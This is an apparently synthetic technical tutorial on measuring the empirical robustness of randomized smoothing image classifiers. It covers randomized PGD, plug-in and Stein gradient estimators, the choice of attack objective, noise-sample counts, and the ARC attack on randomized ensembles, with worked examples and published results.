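# Measuring the empirical robustness of randomized smoothing classifiers with randomized PGD attacks

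## Smoothed classifiers and what accuracy under attack means for them

Randomized smoothing is a way of making a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, harder to fool. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its now standard form and proved that small enough changes to the image cannot alter the result. The classifier often withstands larger changes than the proof covers, so researchers also attack it and measure the share of test images it still labels correctly. This share, called empirical robust accuracy, depends on the attack as well as the classifier.

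### Adversarial examples and the PGD loop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version: a misclassified input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x. The distance needs a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can cost as much as a slight change to many. The points within the attacker's reach form a ball around x,

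B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε },

and ε is the perturbation budget. Some figures from Cohen and colleagues give a sense of scale. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 pays for a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, used ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 3.0 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

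The attacker wants the point in the ball where the model does worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximisation: over all x′ in the ball, make the loss L(x′, y) as large as possible, where the loss grows as the model gives less probability to the true label y. For a large network the exact maximum is usually out of computational reach, and evaluators approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The loop begins at a random point of the ball,

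x⁰ = x + η, with η drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε around zero,

and then repeats two operations for a fixed number of steps:

x̃ᵗ = xᵗ⁻¹ + α · ∇L(xᵗ⁻¹, y) / ‖∇L(xᵗ⁻¹, y)‖₂

xᵗ = x + (x̃ᵗ − x) · ε / max(ε, ‖x̃ᵗ − x‖₂)

The first operation moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same length α, however steep the loss is. The second operation, the projection, moves any point outside the ball straight back to the surface and leaves other points where they are. With a budget of 0.5, a point at distance 0.6 from x has its displacement multiplied by five sixths. For ℓ∞ budgets, the attacker instead steps along the sign of the gradient and clips each pixel. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

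When PGD attacks an ordinary network, only the starting point is random. The gradient is exact, so PGD follows the same path every time from a given start. Mądry and colleagues found that on such networks the loss levelled off after a few steps, and that 100,000 random starts on the same image reached very similar final losses. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as good as an attack using only gradients can be, though they granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. Their evidence comes from networks with exact gradients, and the gradient of a smoothed classifier can't be computed exactly.

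### The base classifier, the smoothed classifier and its soft version

Let f be the base classifier, an ordinary network that takes an image and returns a class. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return once Gaussian noise has been added to the image:

g(x) = argmax over c of P( f(x + ξ) = c ), with ξ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at σ = 0.25 a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 14, while the attacker's perturbation is limited to a length of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change drowns out the small deliberate one. A network trained only on clean images would do badly on inputs this noisy, so they train f on images with the same level of noise. More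 noise still lowers accuracy. Their smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled 83% of unattacked images correctly at σ = 0.12 and only 47% at σ = 1.00, although the higher noise level gave guarantees at larger radii.

Most networks compute a probability for each class, F(x), and f simply picks the largest. Averaging these probabilities over the noise gives the soft smoothed classifier:

G(x) = E[ F(x + ξ) ].

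Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attack G in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. The output of g is a label, which is constant within regions and jumps at their borders, so it gives PGD no gradient to follow. G changes gradually, and their experiments showed that adversarial examples for G are also good adversarial examples for g.

The vote and the average can still disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and F gives the first class a probability of 0.51 on 60% of noisy copies and 0.01 on the other 40%. The first class wins the vote, so g returns it, but its average probability under G is only 0.31. The literature does not always distinguish the two methods. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) points out that an earlier version of randomized smoothing bases its prediction on the averaged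 output, whereas Cohen and colleagues use the vote.

### Prediction by vote, and abstention

The probabilities in the definition of g are integrals over all possible noise, and for a neural network they have no usable formula. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate g(x) with a procedure they call PREDICT. The defender draws n noise vectors, adds each to x, runs the n noisy copies through f and counts the labels. A binomial test then computes how likely a split at least this uneven between the two most frequent classes would be if both were equally probable. If that probability is at most a chosen threshold α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains, returning no class. The test keeps the probability of returning a class other than g(x) at or below α.

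With n = 100, α = 0.001 and all votes falling on two classes, PREDICT returns a label only if one class gets at least 67 votes, and otherwise abstains. With 10,000 copies, about 5,165 votes are enough. The number of copies therefore matters for images near the boundary. If f returns the correct label for 60% of noisy copies of an image and a single wrong label for the rest, g is correct, but PREDICT with 100 copies returns the correct label in only about 9% of runs and abstains in nearly all the others. With 1,000 copies, it returns the correct label in more than 99% of runs.

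On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues measured the following shares of test images:

| Vote count n | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Raising the number of copies, n, from 100 to 10,000 increased the time per prediction from 0.15 to 15 seconds and reduced abstentions by 11 points, of which 4 became correct answers and 7 became errors. A small n therefore loses little on unattacked images. Cohen and colleagues note, however, that an adversary can look for a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier g is still correct at that point, but PREDICT abstains most of the time. Any accuracy figure for the attacked classifier therefore depends on how one counts abstentions.

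### A lower bound from the certificate, an upper bound from the attack

The guarantee behind smoothing concerns g itself. If f returns the leading class on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, then g returns that same class at every point closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and the distance is ℓ2. For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.32. The formula uses nothing about f except its class probabilities under noise, a property that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls "black-box" and that lets the method work with any network.

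Since p_A is unknown, a second procedure, CERTIFY, replaces it with a lower confidence limit computed from a much larger sample (100,000 noisy copies in most of the experiments). With the usual settings, the chance that CERTIFY issues an invalid radius for a given image is at most 0.1%. Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that receive the correct label and a radius of at least ε.

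True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which g returns the correct class at every point of the ball. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, and the gap can be wide. Part of the gap comes from sampling, because even when all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence limit stays slightly under 1, so a classifier with σ = 0.25 can never obtain a certified radius above about 0.95. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore drops from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1.0, which does not show that an attacker could succeed on every image. The rest of the gap comes from the theorem, which has to hold for the worst f consistent with p_A. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier whose prediction never changes, although its certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero.

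An attack bounds the same quantity from above. It tests some points of the ball and leaves the others untested. One misclassified point proves that g is not robust on that image, whereas an unsuccessful search leaves open whether a better one would have succeeded. Up to sampling error,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.5, certified accuracy is 42% and accuracy on unattacked images is 77%. An attack that left the images unchanged would give a measured accuracy of 77%. Stronger attacks lower the measured accuracy towards the true value, and a result clearly below 42% would point to a mistake in the evaluation.

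A weak attack always overstates a defence's robustness. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, showed how large the error can be. One of the defences they re-examined applied random transformations to ImageNet pictures before classifying them. It kept 36% accuracy under the original style of evaluation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2 brightness levels out of 255, but less than 1% under their stronger attack. The defence came with no certificate, so there was no lower bound on its accuracy to compare with the 36%.

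The two bounds enclose the true value only if they refer to the same classifier, norm, budget and set of inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value, and it computes accuracy under attack only over inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The paper rightly presents the comparison as a consistency check, not a proof.

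### Single draws, votes and the two sample counts

The picture-transforming defence and the smoothed classifier are both called "randomized", but they use randomness differently. Some defences make one random draw per prediction and return the result. Randomized ensembles, which *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) studies, pick one of several networks at random each time. Classifying a single noisy copy of an image, which amounts to smoothing with n = 1, also relies on one draw. The same altered image may then be classified correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the next, so *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) argues that a fixed set of adversarial examples no longer makes sense. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) instead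 use the probability, over the classifier's own randomness, that it returns the correct label. Averaging that probability over the test set gives the expected accuracy. Weak attacks are a problem here too, as *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that existing adaptive attacks had made randomized ensembles look more robust than they were.

A smoothed classifier uses randomness only to approximate a fixed function g, and the approximation improves as n grows. An adversarial example is therefore well defined again, as a point in the ball where g returns the wrong class. The same attack can affect a smoothed classifier very differently from a defence that uses a single random draw. Suppose a perturbation lowers the share of noisy copies that f labels correctly from 60% to 40%, and f assigns all the others to one rival class. The single-draw defence loses 20 points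 of expected accuracy on that image, while the smoothed classifier's prediction changes from right to wrong.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether unpredictability itself protects a smoothed classifier. They fixed the random seed so that every prediction used the same noise, then ran PGD against this version and the normal one on CIFAR-10. With about five or more noisy copies, the two versions had the same robust accuracy. They attribute the protection to averaging over nearby points. The result supports treating g as the object under test and the noise in the vote as measurement error.

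The attacker usually knows f and σ but not the defender's noise draws, so at each PGD step the attacker draws m fresh noise vectors and averages over them to estimate the gradient of the loss of G. PGD with this estimated gradient is randomized PGD. The defender sets the vote count n, and the attacker sets the attack sample count m independently. Papers use different symbols for m. Cohen and colleagues write k and set it to 1,000, while Moon and colleagues write M.

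Däubener and Fischer attacked six stochastic networks, varying the number of samples used for the attack separately from the number used for each prediction. With 100 attack samples, raising the number of prediction samples from 1 to 100 changed accuracy under attack by at most 3.3 points, and by less than one point in the two networks that add Gaussian noise to their input. Raising the number of attack samples instead lowered accuracy. Their main experiments used a one-step attack, and their networks average class scores where PREDICT counts votes, so the figures do not carry over directly to g. Still, the difference arises because more prediction samples make the estimate of the classifier's output at the attack's final point more precise but do not help the attack find a more damaging point. An evaluator can therefore use 10,000 noisy copies for each prediction and still overstate robustness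 if every attack step followed a gradient estimated from a single copy.

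## The attack objective and its gradient estimate

Before an attacker can estimate a gradient, they have to choose the function to differentiate. The smoothed classifier g decides by vote, so the natural choice is the share of noisy copies that f labels correctly. With m noise draws ξ₁, …, ξₘ, that share is

S(x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ f(x′ + ξᵢ) = y ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. PGD can't use it, for the same reason that it can't use g: the share changes only when a copy crosses a border between classes, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

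The exact probability that the share estimates, P( f(x′ + ξ) = y ), has a useful gradient. Averaging over all possible noise smooths out the jumps, because a small shift of the image moves only a small part of the noise distribution across the decision boundary. But the attacker can't recover that gradient by differentiating individual votes.

### Replacing votes with probabilities

Salman and colleagues attack the soft smoothed classifier G instead, and one of their two derivations shows how G relates to the vote. A network first computes a score z_c for every class c, and f picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

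softmax_β(z)_c = exp(β z_c) / Σ_k exp(β z_k).

As β grows, the probability of the top class approaches 1 and the others approach 0, which reproduces the vote. At β = 1, the formula gives the ordinary probabilities F, so an attack on G targets a softened version of the vote.

A larger β would approximate the real vote more closely, and Salman and colleagues suggest trying this, but they expect it to make the optimisation harder. A two-class example shows why. If the true class leads by one unit of score on a noisy copy, then at β = 1 its probability is 0.73, and the slope of that probability with respect to the lead is about 0.20. At β = 10 the probability is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.0005. The larger β therefore gives almost no gradient on any copy that isn't already near the border.

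### Where the logarithm goes

Write F_y for the probability that the network gives to the true label. Salman and colleagues look for the point in the ball that maximises

−log E[ F_y(x′ + ξ) ],

the loss of the averaged probability. Cohen and colleagues had used a very similar expression,

E[ −log F_y(x′ + ξ) ],

the average of the losses. The only difference is whether the attacker averages before or after taking the logarithm.

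To see why this matters, compare the gradients. Let Fᵢ be the true-label probability on the i-th noisy copy and ℓᵢ = −log Fᵢ its loss. The chain rule gives ∇Fᵢ = −Fᵢ ∇ℓᵢ. With m draws in place of the expectation, the gradient of the first objective is

−Σᵢ ∇Fᵢ / Σⱼ Fⱼ = Σᵢ ( Fᵢ / Σⱼ Fⱼ ) ∇ℓᵢ,

and the gradient of the second is

Σᵢ (1/m) ∇ℓᵢ.

Both gradients are weighted sums of the same m loss gradients. The first objective weights each copy by its share of the total probability, while the second weights all copies equally.

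Suppose there are three copies, with true-label probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.01. Their sum is 1.51, so the first objective gives them weights of about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.007. The second gives each copy a weight of one third. The loss gradients also differ in length. With two classes, the length of ∇ℓᵢ is proportional to 1 − Fᵢ, so the loss is steepest on the copy that the network already gets wrong. If the score lead of the true class is equally sensitive to the image on all three copies, their shares of the total weighted gradient length are as follows.

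| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label probability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Share of pull, loss of the average | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| Share of pull, average of the losses | 7% | 27% | 66% |

The first objective puts most of the gradient's weight on the noisy copy nearest the decision boundary, whose vote a small change could flip, while the second puts two thirds of the weight on a copy that is already misclassified.

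Suppose the attacker can make one of two changes. Lowering the third copy's true-class probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes no vote, while lowering the second copy's from 0.6 to 0.4 turns a two-to-one vote for the true class into a two-to-one vote against it. The loss of the averaged probability rises by 0.007 for the first change and 0.14 for the second, so an attacker maximizing it would choose the change that flips the result. The average of the losses rises by 1.54 for the first change and 0.14 for the second, so an attacker maximizing that would choose the change that has no effect on the vote.

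Salman and colleagues describe maximising the average of the losses as finding an adversarial example for the base network that survives Gaussian noise. This is harder than changing the smoothed classifier's vote, which only requires enough noisy copies to change class. Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 noise draws on each of 20 steps, with a step length of 0.1, and their attack was still weak. They conceded that their objective was not the one an attacker cares about. Salman and colleagues cite the attack's weakness as evidence that the difference between the two objectives is crucial in practice. With so many draws, the gradient estimates should have been fairly precise, which suggests that the objective made the attack weak.

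The mistake is easy to make in code. The standard cross-entropy function in a deep-learning library takes a batch of inputs and returns the mean of their losses, so an evaluator who passes it m noisy copies as a batch gets the second objective. To get the first, the evaluator has to explicitly average the copies' probabilities and then take the logarithm.

Even the right objective only approximates the attacker's goal when there are many classes, because it lowers the true label's average probability regardless of which labels gain it. With ten classes, G still classifies an image correctly if the true label has an average probability of 0.40 and the other nine have 0.067 each. G misclassifies an image if the true label has 0.45 and another label has 0.50, even though the loss is lower than for the first image.

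### The plug-in estimator and its bias

The exact gradient of the first objective contains an integral over thousands of dimensions. Salman and colleagues replace the integral with an average over m independent noise draws and differentiate the result:

v = ∇ [ −log ( (1/m) Σᵢ F_y(x′ + ξᵢ) ) ].

This is the plug-in estimator, which replaces the expectation in the formula with a sample average. If F is smooth, the estimator converges to the true gradient as m grows. For any finite m it is biased, meaning its average over many repetitions differs from the true gradient, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

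The bias shrinks as m grows. Take an image for which F_y is 0.9 on half of all noise draws and 0.1 on the other half. The true average is 0.5, so the true loss is 0.69. An attacker who estimates the loss from one draw gets either 0.11 or 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The mean falls to 0.95 with two draws and about 0.70 with 100. With m = 1 there is nothing to average before taking the logarithm, so the objective is the same as the average of the losses, which failed for Cohen and colleagues.

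PGD's normalised steps complicate this. The plug-in gradient v is −Σ∇Fᵢ divided by the positive number ΣFⱼ, which cancels when v is divided by its length. The step therefore follows the direction of −Σ∇Fᵢ, which is an unbiased estimate of a multiple of −∇G_y, so the bias does little harm when there are many draws. With one draw, normalising discards the size of the gradient, which the attack needs. A copy that the network already misclassifies has a very small ∇F, which indicates that there is little to gain from it, but after normalisation it moves the image as far as a copy on the decision boundary would. The number of draws m needed in practice has to be measured, but there is already reason to distrust an attack that uses one draw per step.

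Despite the bias, the plug-in estimator gave Salman and colleagues their strongest attacks. They also used it outside PGD, in an attack called DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which looks for the closest adversarial example instead of the most damaging one within a fixed budget.

### An unbiased estimator that needs no gradients

There is another way to estimate the gradient, which never differentiates the network. Since the logarithm doesn't change which point is best, the attacker can simply minimise G_y. Written as an integral,

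G_y(x′) = ∫ F_y(t) φ(t − x′) dt,

where φ is the density of the Gaussian noise. The image x′ appears only inside φ, so one can differentiate the density and leave the network alone. The derivative of φ(t − x′) with respect to x′ is φ(t − x′) · (t − x′)/σ², and since t − x′ is the noise ξ,

∇G_y(x′) = E[ (ξ/σ²) · F_y(x′ + ξ) ].

This identity is Stein's lemma. The estimator averages (ξᵢ/σ²) · Fᵢ over m draws. It is unbiased and needs only forward passes through the network, which saves time and memory. It also works when f returns only a label, so in principle the attack can target the vote itself, without a softmax.

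Salman and colleagues tried it and found the attack quite weak. They suspect that the estimate varies too much from one set of draws to the next, and a rough calculation for CIFAR-10 supports this. Each term in the average is a probability Fᵢ times a random vector of length about √3072/σ, so at σ = 0.25 the term has length about 222Fᵢ. The gradient being estimated is tiny by comparison, since a result in their appendix implies that the gradient of any smoothed probability has length at most 0.4/σ, or 1.6 here.

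If G_y is one half, the random error after 128 draws, the largest count listed for the evaluations, has a length of at least about 9.8. The estimated direction is then on average more than 80 degrees from the true one, which is close to a random guess. The attacker would need at least 4,800 draws per step just to reduce the error to the length of the gradient.

The plug-in estimator does better because each draw provides more information. A backward pass through the network returns 3,072 partial derivatives, one for each pixel value, while a forward pass returns one number for the true label, from which the attacker can learn only whether a random direction helped. The plug-in estimator requires the network to be differentiable and the attacker to have access to its weights.

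### The complete loop

Randomized PGD uses the plug-in gradient in the PGD loop. With an ℓ2 budget ε and T steps of length α, one run goes as follows.

```
Input: image x, true label y, network F, noise level σ,
       budget ε, sample count m, steps T, step length α

x' = x + (random point of the L2 ball of radius ε)

repeat T times:
    draw ξ_1, ..., ξ_m independently from N(0, σ²I)
    p  = (1/m) * sum over i of F_y(x' + ξ_i)
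    v  = gradient of -log(p) with respect to x'
    x' = x' + α * v / ‖v‖
    d  = x' - x
    x' = x + d * ε / max(ε, ‖d‖)

return x'
```

The loop returns an image without noise, and the defender adds their own noise before the vote. The perturbation budget applies only to d, because the defender would add noise anyway.

Each run takes m × T forward and backward passes per image. With 1,000 draws and 20 steps, that is 20,000 passes, compared with 20 for ordinary PGD on a network without noise. Salman and colleagues set the step length to 2ε/T, so the whole path is 2ε long, just enough to cross the ball.

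### Fresh noise or the same noise at every step

The loop above draws new noise at every step, as Cohen and colleagues did. Moving the line that draws the noise above "repeat" gives a variant that uses the same m noise vectors throughout. Salman and colleagues reuse noise this way when they generate adversarial examples for training, and say that intuitively it stabilises the attack.

Reusing the same noise draws at every step makes the attack an ordinary deterministic one. The estimated loss is then a fixed function of x′ with an exact gradient, and PGD can increase it steadily. With fresh draws, the function changes at every step, so successive gradients partly conflict and the image may jitter around a good point without settling on it.

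Reusing the same noise draws at every step may lead the attacker to a point that fools the classifier only under those draws. With m = 1, reuse means attacking a single noisy copy of the image. The result reliably fools f on that copy, but the defender will use other noise. Over 20 steps with 128 draws each, an attack with fresh noise uses 2,560 different noise vectors, while one that reuses its draws uses 128 for the same amount of computation. Fresh noise also makes the gradient errors independent from step to step, so they tend to cancel over the run, whereas reused draws push the image in the same wrong direction every time.

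This drawback matters less for training. Salman and colleagues add the same noise vectors to the finished adversarial image and train the network on those copies, so a perturbation fitted to them is still a hard example. In an evaluation, the defender's draws are independent of the attacker's, so fresh noise is the safer default, at least if m is small. An evaluator who prefers to reuse noise can check for overfitting by recomputing the loss at the final point with new draws. A large drop means that part of the attack's apparent progress came from fitting the original noise sample.

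### Where averaging misleads: randomized ensembles

Averaging over the randomness suits a smoothed classifier because the defender averages too. It can fail badly against a defence that doesn't, such as a randomized ensemble, which uses network fᵢ with probability wᵢ for each prediction. The attacker wants the perturbation δ that makes the expected accuracy

A(δ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[ fᵢ(x + δ) = y ]

as low as possible. The usual attack runs PGD on the expected loss, Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ. With only a handful of networks the attacker can compute this sum exactly, so there is no sampling error to worry about. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the attack can nevertheless miss perturbations that exist. They call it adaptive PGD and shorten that to APGD, which elsewhere usually stands for a different attack, Auto-PGD.

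The problem appears even with two linear classifiers. Suppose an image has two coordinates, which the attacker changes by δ₁ and δ₂. The first classifier is correct when 1 + δ₁ is positive, and the second when 1 + δ₂ is positive. The defender picks each half the time, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.2. Changing the first coordinate by −1.2 fools the first classifier but not the second, so expected accuracy falls to 50%. The attacker can't do better, because fooling both would take a perturbation of length at least 1.41.

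In PGD on the expected loss, the first network's gradient points along the first coordinate and the second's along the second, so their sum points along the diagonal. PGD ends up at (−0.85, −0.85), where both networks have a score of 0.15 and are still correct. The measured accuracy under this attack is therefore 100%, but the true value is 50%.

PGD has found the maximum of the expected loss, which is 0.62 at the diagonal point and 0.56 at the point that fools the first network. If PGD started at a successful perturbation, it would move away from it. The diagonal point is the worst case for a different defence, one that averages the two scores before deciding.

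Dbouk and Shanbhag make this precise for ensembles of linear two-class networks. At each step, PGD on the expected loss moves exactly as it would against a single linear classifier with weight vector

Σᵢ wᵢ λᵢ uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the weight vector of network i and λᵢ is the probability that this network currently gives to the wrong class. The attack is aimed at this auxiliary classifier, which the defender may never run. The sum also depends on the lengths of the uᵢ, so a network that the defender seldom picks can dominate the attack if its gradients are steep.

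They then define an attack as consistent if it finds a perturbation within the budget that lowers the expected accuracy whenever one exists and all the networks classify the image correctly. PGD on the expected loss is inconsistent. Their counterexample uses two networks with exactly opposite weight vectors and a starting point where the two gradients cancel. PGD then never leaves the starting point, although under the ℓ2 norm the budget is twice the distance to either network's decision boundary.

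PGD gets stuck this way only from a narrow set of starting points. The unmodified image is one of them, but a random start would almost always break the balance, and the attack would then succeed. The example with perpendicular borders is more worrying because PGD fails there from practically any start.

Averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm, which fixed the attack on smoothed classifiers, doesn't help in that example. The average true-label probability is 0.54 at the diagonal point and 0.59 at the point that fools the first network, so the attacker still chooses the diagonal point. The softmax probabilities change too gradually to reflect that one of the two networks has changed its answer. Multiplying the scores by five reverses the order, giving 0.68 at the diagonal point and 0.63 at the other. The problem is less severe under Gaussian smoothing because the vote comes from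 a continuous range of noisy copies and its shares also change gradually, whereas with two networks the expected accuracy can only change in steps of one half.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that works on the expected accuracy directly. ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers, goes through the networks one at a time, beginning with the one that the defender picks most often. For linear networks it does the following:

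1. Find the shortest direction from the image to the current network's border.
2. Add enough of that direction to the existing perturbation to fool the current network, if the budget allows it at all, and rescale the result to length ε.
3. Compute the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble at the new point, and keep the new perturbation only if the accuracy has not gone up.

In the example with two coordinates, ARC first tries (−1.2, 0). This fools the first network and lowers expected accuracy from 100% to 50%, so ARC keeps the perturbation. For the second network it tries roughly (−0.23, −1.18), which fools that network but makes the first one correct again. Expected accuracy is still 50%, so the two perturbations are equally effective. Unlike PGD on the expected loss, ARC has a third step that checks each candidate against expected accuracy, the quantity the attacker wants to lower. ARC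 can compute this quantity exactly because the ensemble has only a few members.

For linear two-class networks, ARC is provably consistent, meaning that it finds a harmful perturbation if one exists, though not necessarily the most harmful one. Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so ARC approximates each network by a linear one around the current point, takes a limited step, and repeats the whole pass many times. The proof does not extend to this version. Searching for the nearest boundary becomes slow when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, considering only four candidate boundaries made the attack more than 14 times faster without weakening it.

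The main target was a defence called boosted adversarial training (BAT). It trains one network on adversarial examples in the usual way, then a second on adversarial examples made for the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the two-network ensemble with its first member alone, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | First network alone, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
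|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the older attack, the ensemble appears to gain 11 to 15 points of robust accuracy from randomness, but under ARC it does worse than its own first member on all four datasets. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the older attack overstates robust accuracy by 4 to 15 points across the networks and datasets tested. The overstatement is smaller than under ℓ∞ everywhere except on SVHN.

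The 61% accuracy under attack measured on CIFAR-10 is too high, and simple arithmetic is enough to show this without a new attack. The ensemble uses its first network about 90% of the time, and ordinary PGD against that network alone fools it on 54.3% of the images. On those perturbed images, the ensemble is right at most about 10% of the time, so its expected accuracy under attack can't exceed about 51%. Attacking each network separately is an easy check for any defence that picks one of a few fixed networks.

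More effort on the same objective didn't strengthen the attack either. Adding a random starting point raised the measured CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 62.8%, and ten restarts raised it to 63.0%. Restarts, which should only make an attack stronger, didn't do so here because the attacker kept the run with the highest expected loss, and a higher expected loss need not mean a lower accuracy. The example with perpendicular borders shows the same reversal.

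The gap can be even wider when the networks have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that encourages the networks in an ensemble to be vulnerable to different perturbations. Each network kept about 87% accuracy against perturbations made for the others but was completely fooled by those made for it. Picking among the three with equal probability gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC. An attack that fooled only one network per image would have left accuracy at about two thirds, so ARC must usually have found perturbations that worked on more than one.

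### Equal probabilities and a random order

These results don't show that randomized ensembles are useless. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* works out exactly when mixing two networks helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each network, and let P be the share on which they can fool either one but never both with the same perturbation. Mixing beats the better network only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, and the best mixture is then always half and half, with an error rate under attack of

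½ (η₁ + η₂ − P).

In the two-coordinate example, all three quantities equal 1, and the formula gives the correct 50%. BAT does badly on this test because its second network has almost no robustness of its own and the two error rates differ greatly.

ARC visits the networks in order of probability, so when the probabilities are all equal, it visits them in the same arbitrary order on every pass, which can bias it towards some of them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* introduces a version that loops over the networks in random order, and compares it with the earlier attacks using nine CIFAR-10 ensembles of four or five networks each. For the three ensembles whose members were adversarially trained independently of one another, accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was as follows.

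| Network type | PGD, averaged losses | PGD, averaged probabilities | ARC | ARC, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 49.3% | 49.3% | 46.7% | 45.8% |
| MobileNetV1 | 52.9% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 49.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 51.4% |

Moving the average inside the logarithm changed the result by less than half a point on all nine ensembles. Random-order ARC was the strongest attack on every ensemble. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points more than the original ARC did, and by 1.9 to 3.5 points more than the better of the two PGD attacks.

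The overstatement is much smaller here than for BAT or DVERGE. Each network in these ensembles is fairly robust by itself, so there are fewer images on which an attacker could easily fool one network but is drawn towards an ineffective compromise between them. The same flawed attack can therefore overstate robustness by 2 points on one ensemble and by 28 on another, and the evaluator can't tell from the attack's output which case applies.

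## How many noise draws and steps the attack needs

An attack on a smoothed classifier can have the right objective and still fail because its gradient estimate is mostly noise. Averaging over more draws reduces the noise but takes more computation. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok introduced this averaging, called expectation over transformation (EOT), in 2018 to make images that kept fooling a classifier under random changes such as rotation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it the same year to break several randomized defences. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a randomized defence, evaluators have typically used 10 to 30 draws. Whether that is enough depends on how noisy the gradient from a single draw is.

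### The alignment of an estimated gradient

The direction of the plug-in gradient depends only on the average of the m single-draw gradients ∇F_y(x′ + ξᵢ). Write s for the true gradient ∇G_y(x′) and eᵢ for the error of one draw, so that each draw contributes s + eᵢ. The errors average to zero over the noise. Let r be the noise-to-signal ratio of one draw, measured in squared lengths:

r = E‖eᵢ‖² / ‖s‖².

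Averaging m independent draws divides the expected squared error by m, which leaves r‖s‖²/m. An image has thousands of pixel values, so an error spread over many directions is almost perpendicular to s. By Pythagoras, the estimated gradient then has a length of about ‖s‖√(1 + r/m), of which ‖s‖ points the right way. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is therefore

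alignment ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/m).

An alignment of 1 means the directions agree, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 | m = 128 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.96 | >0.99 |
| r = 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| r = 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

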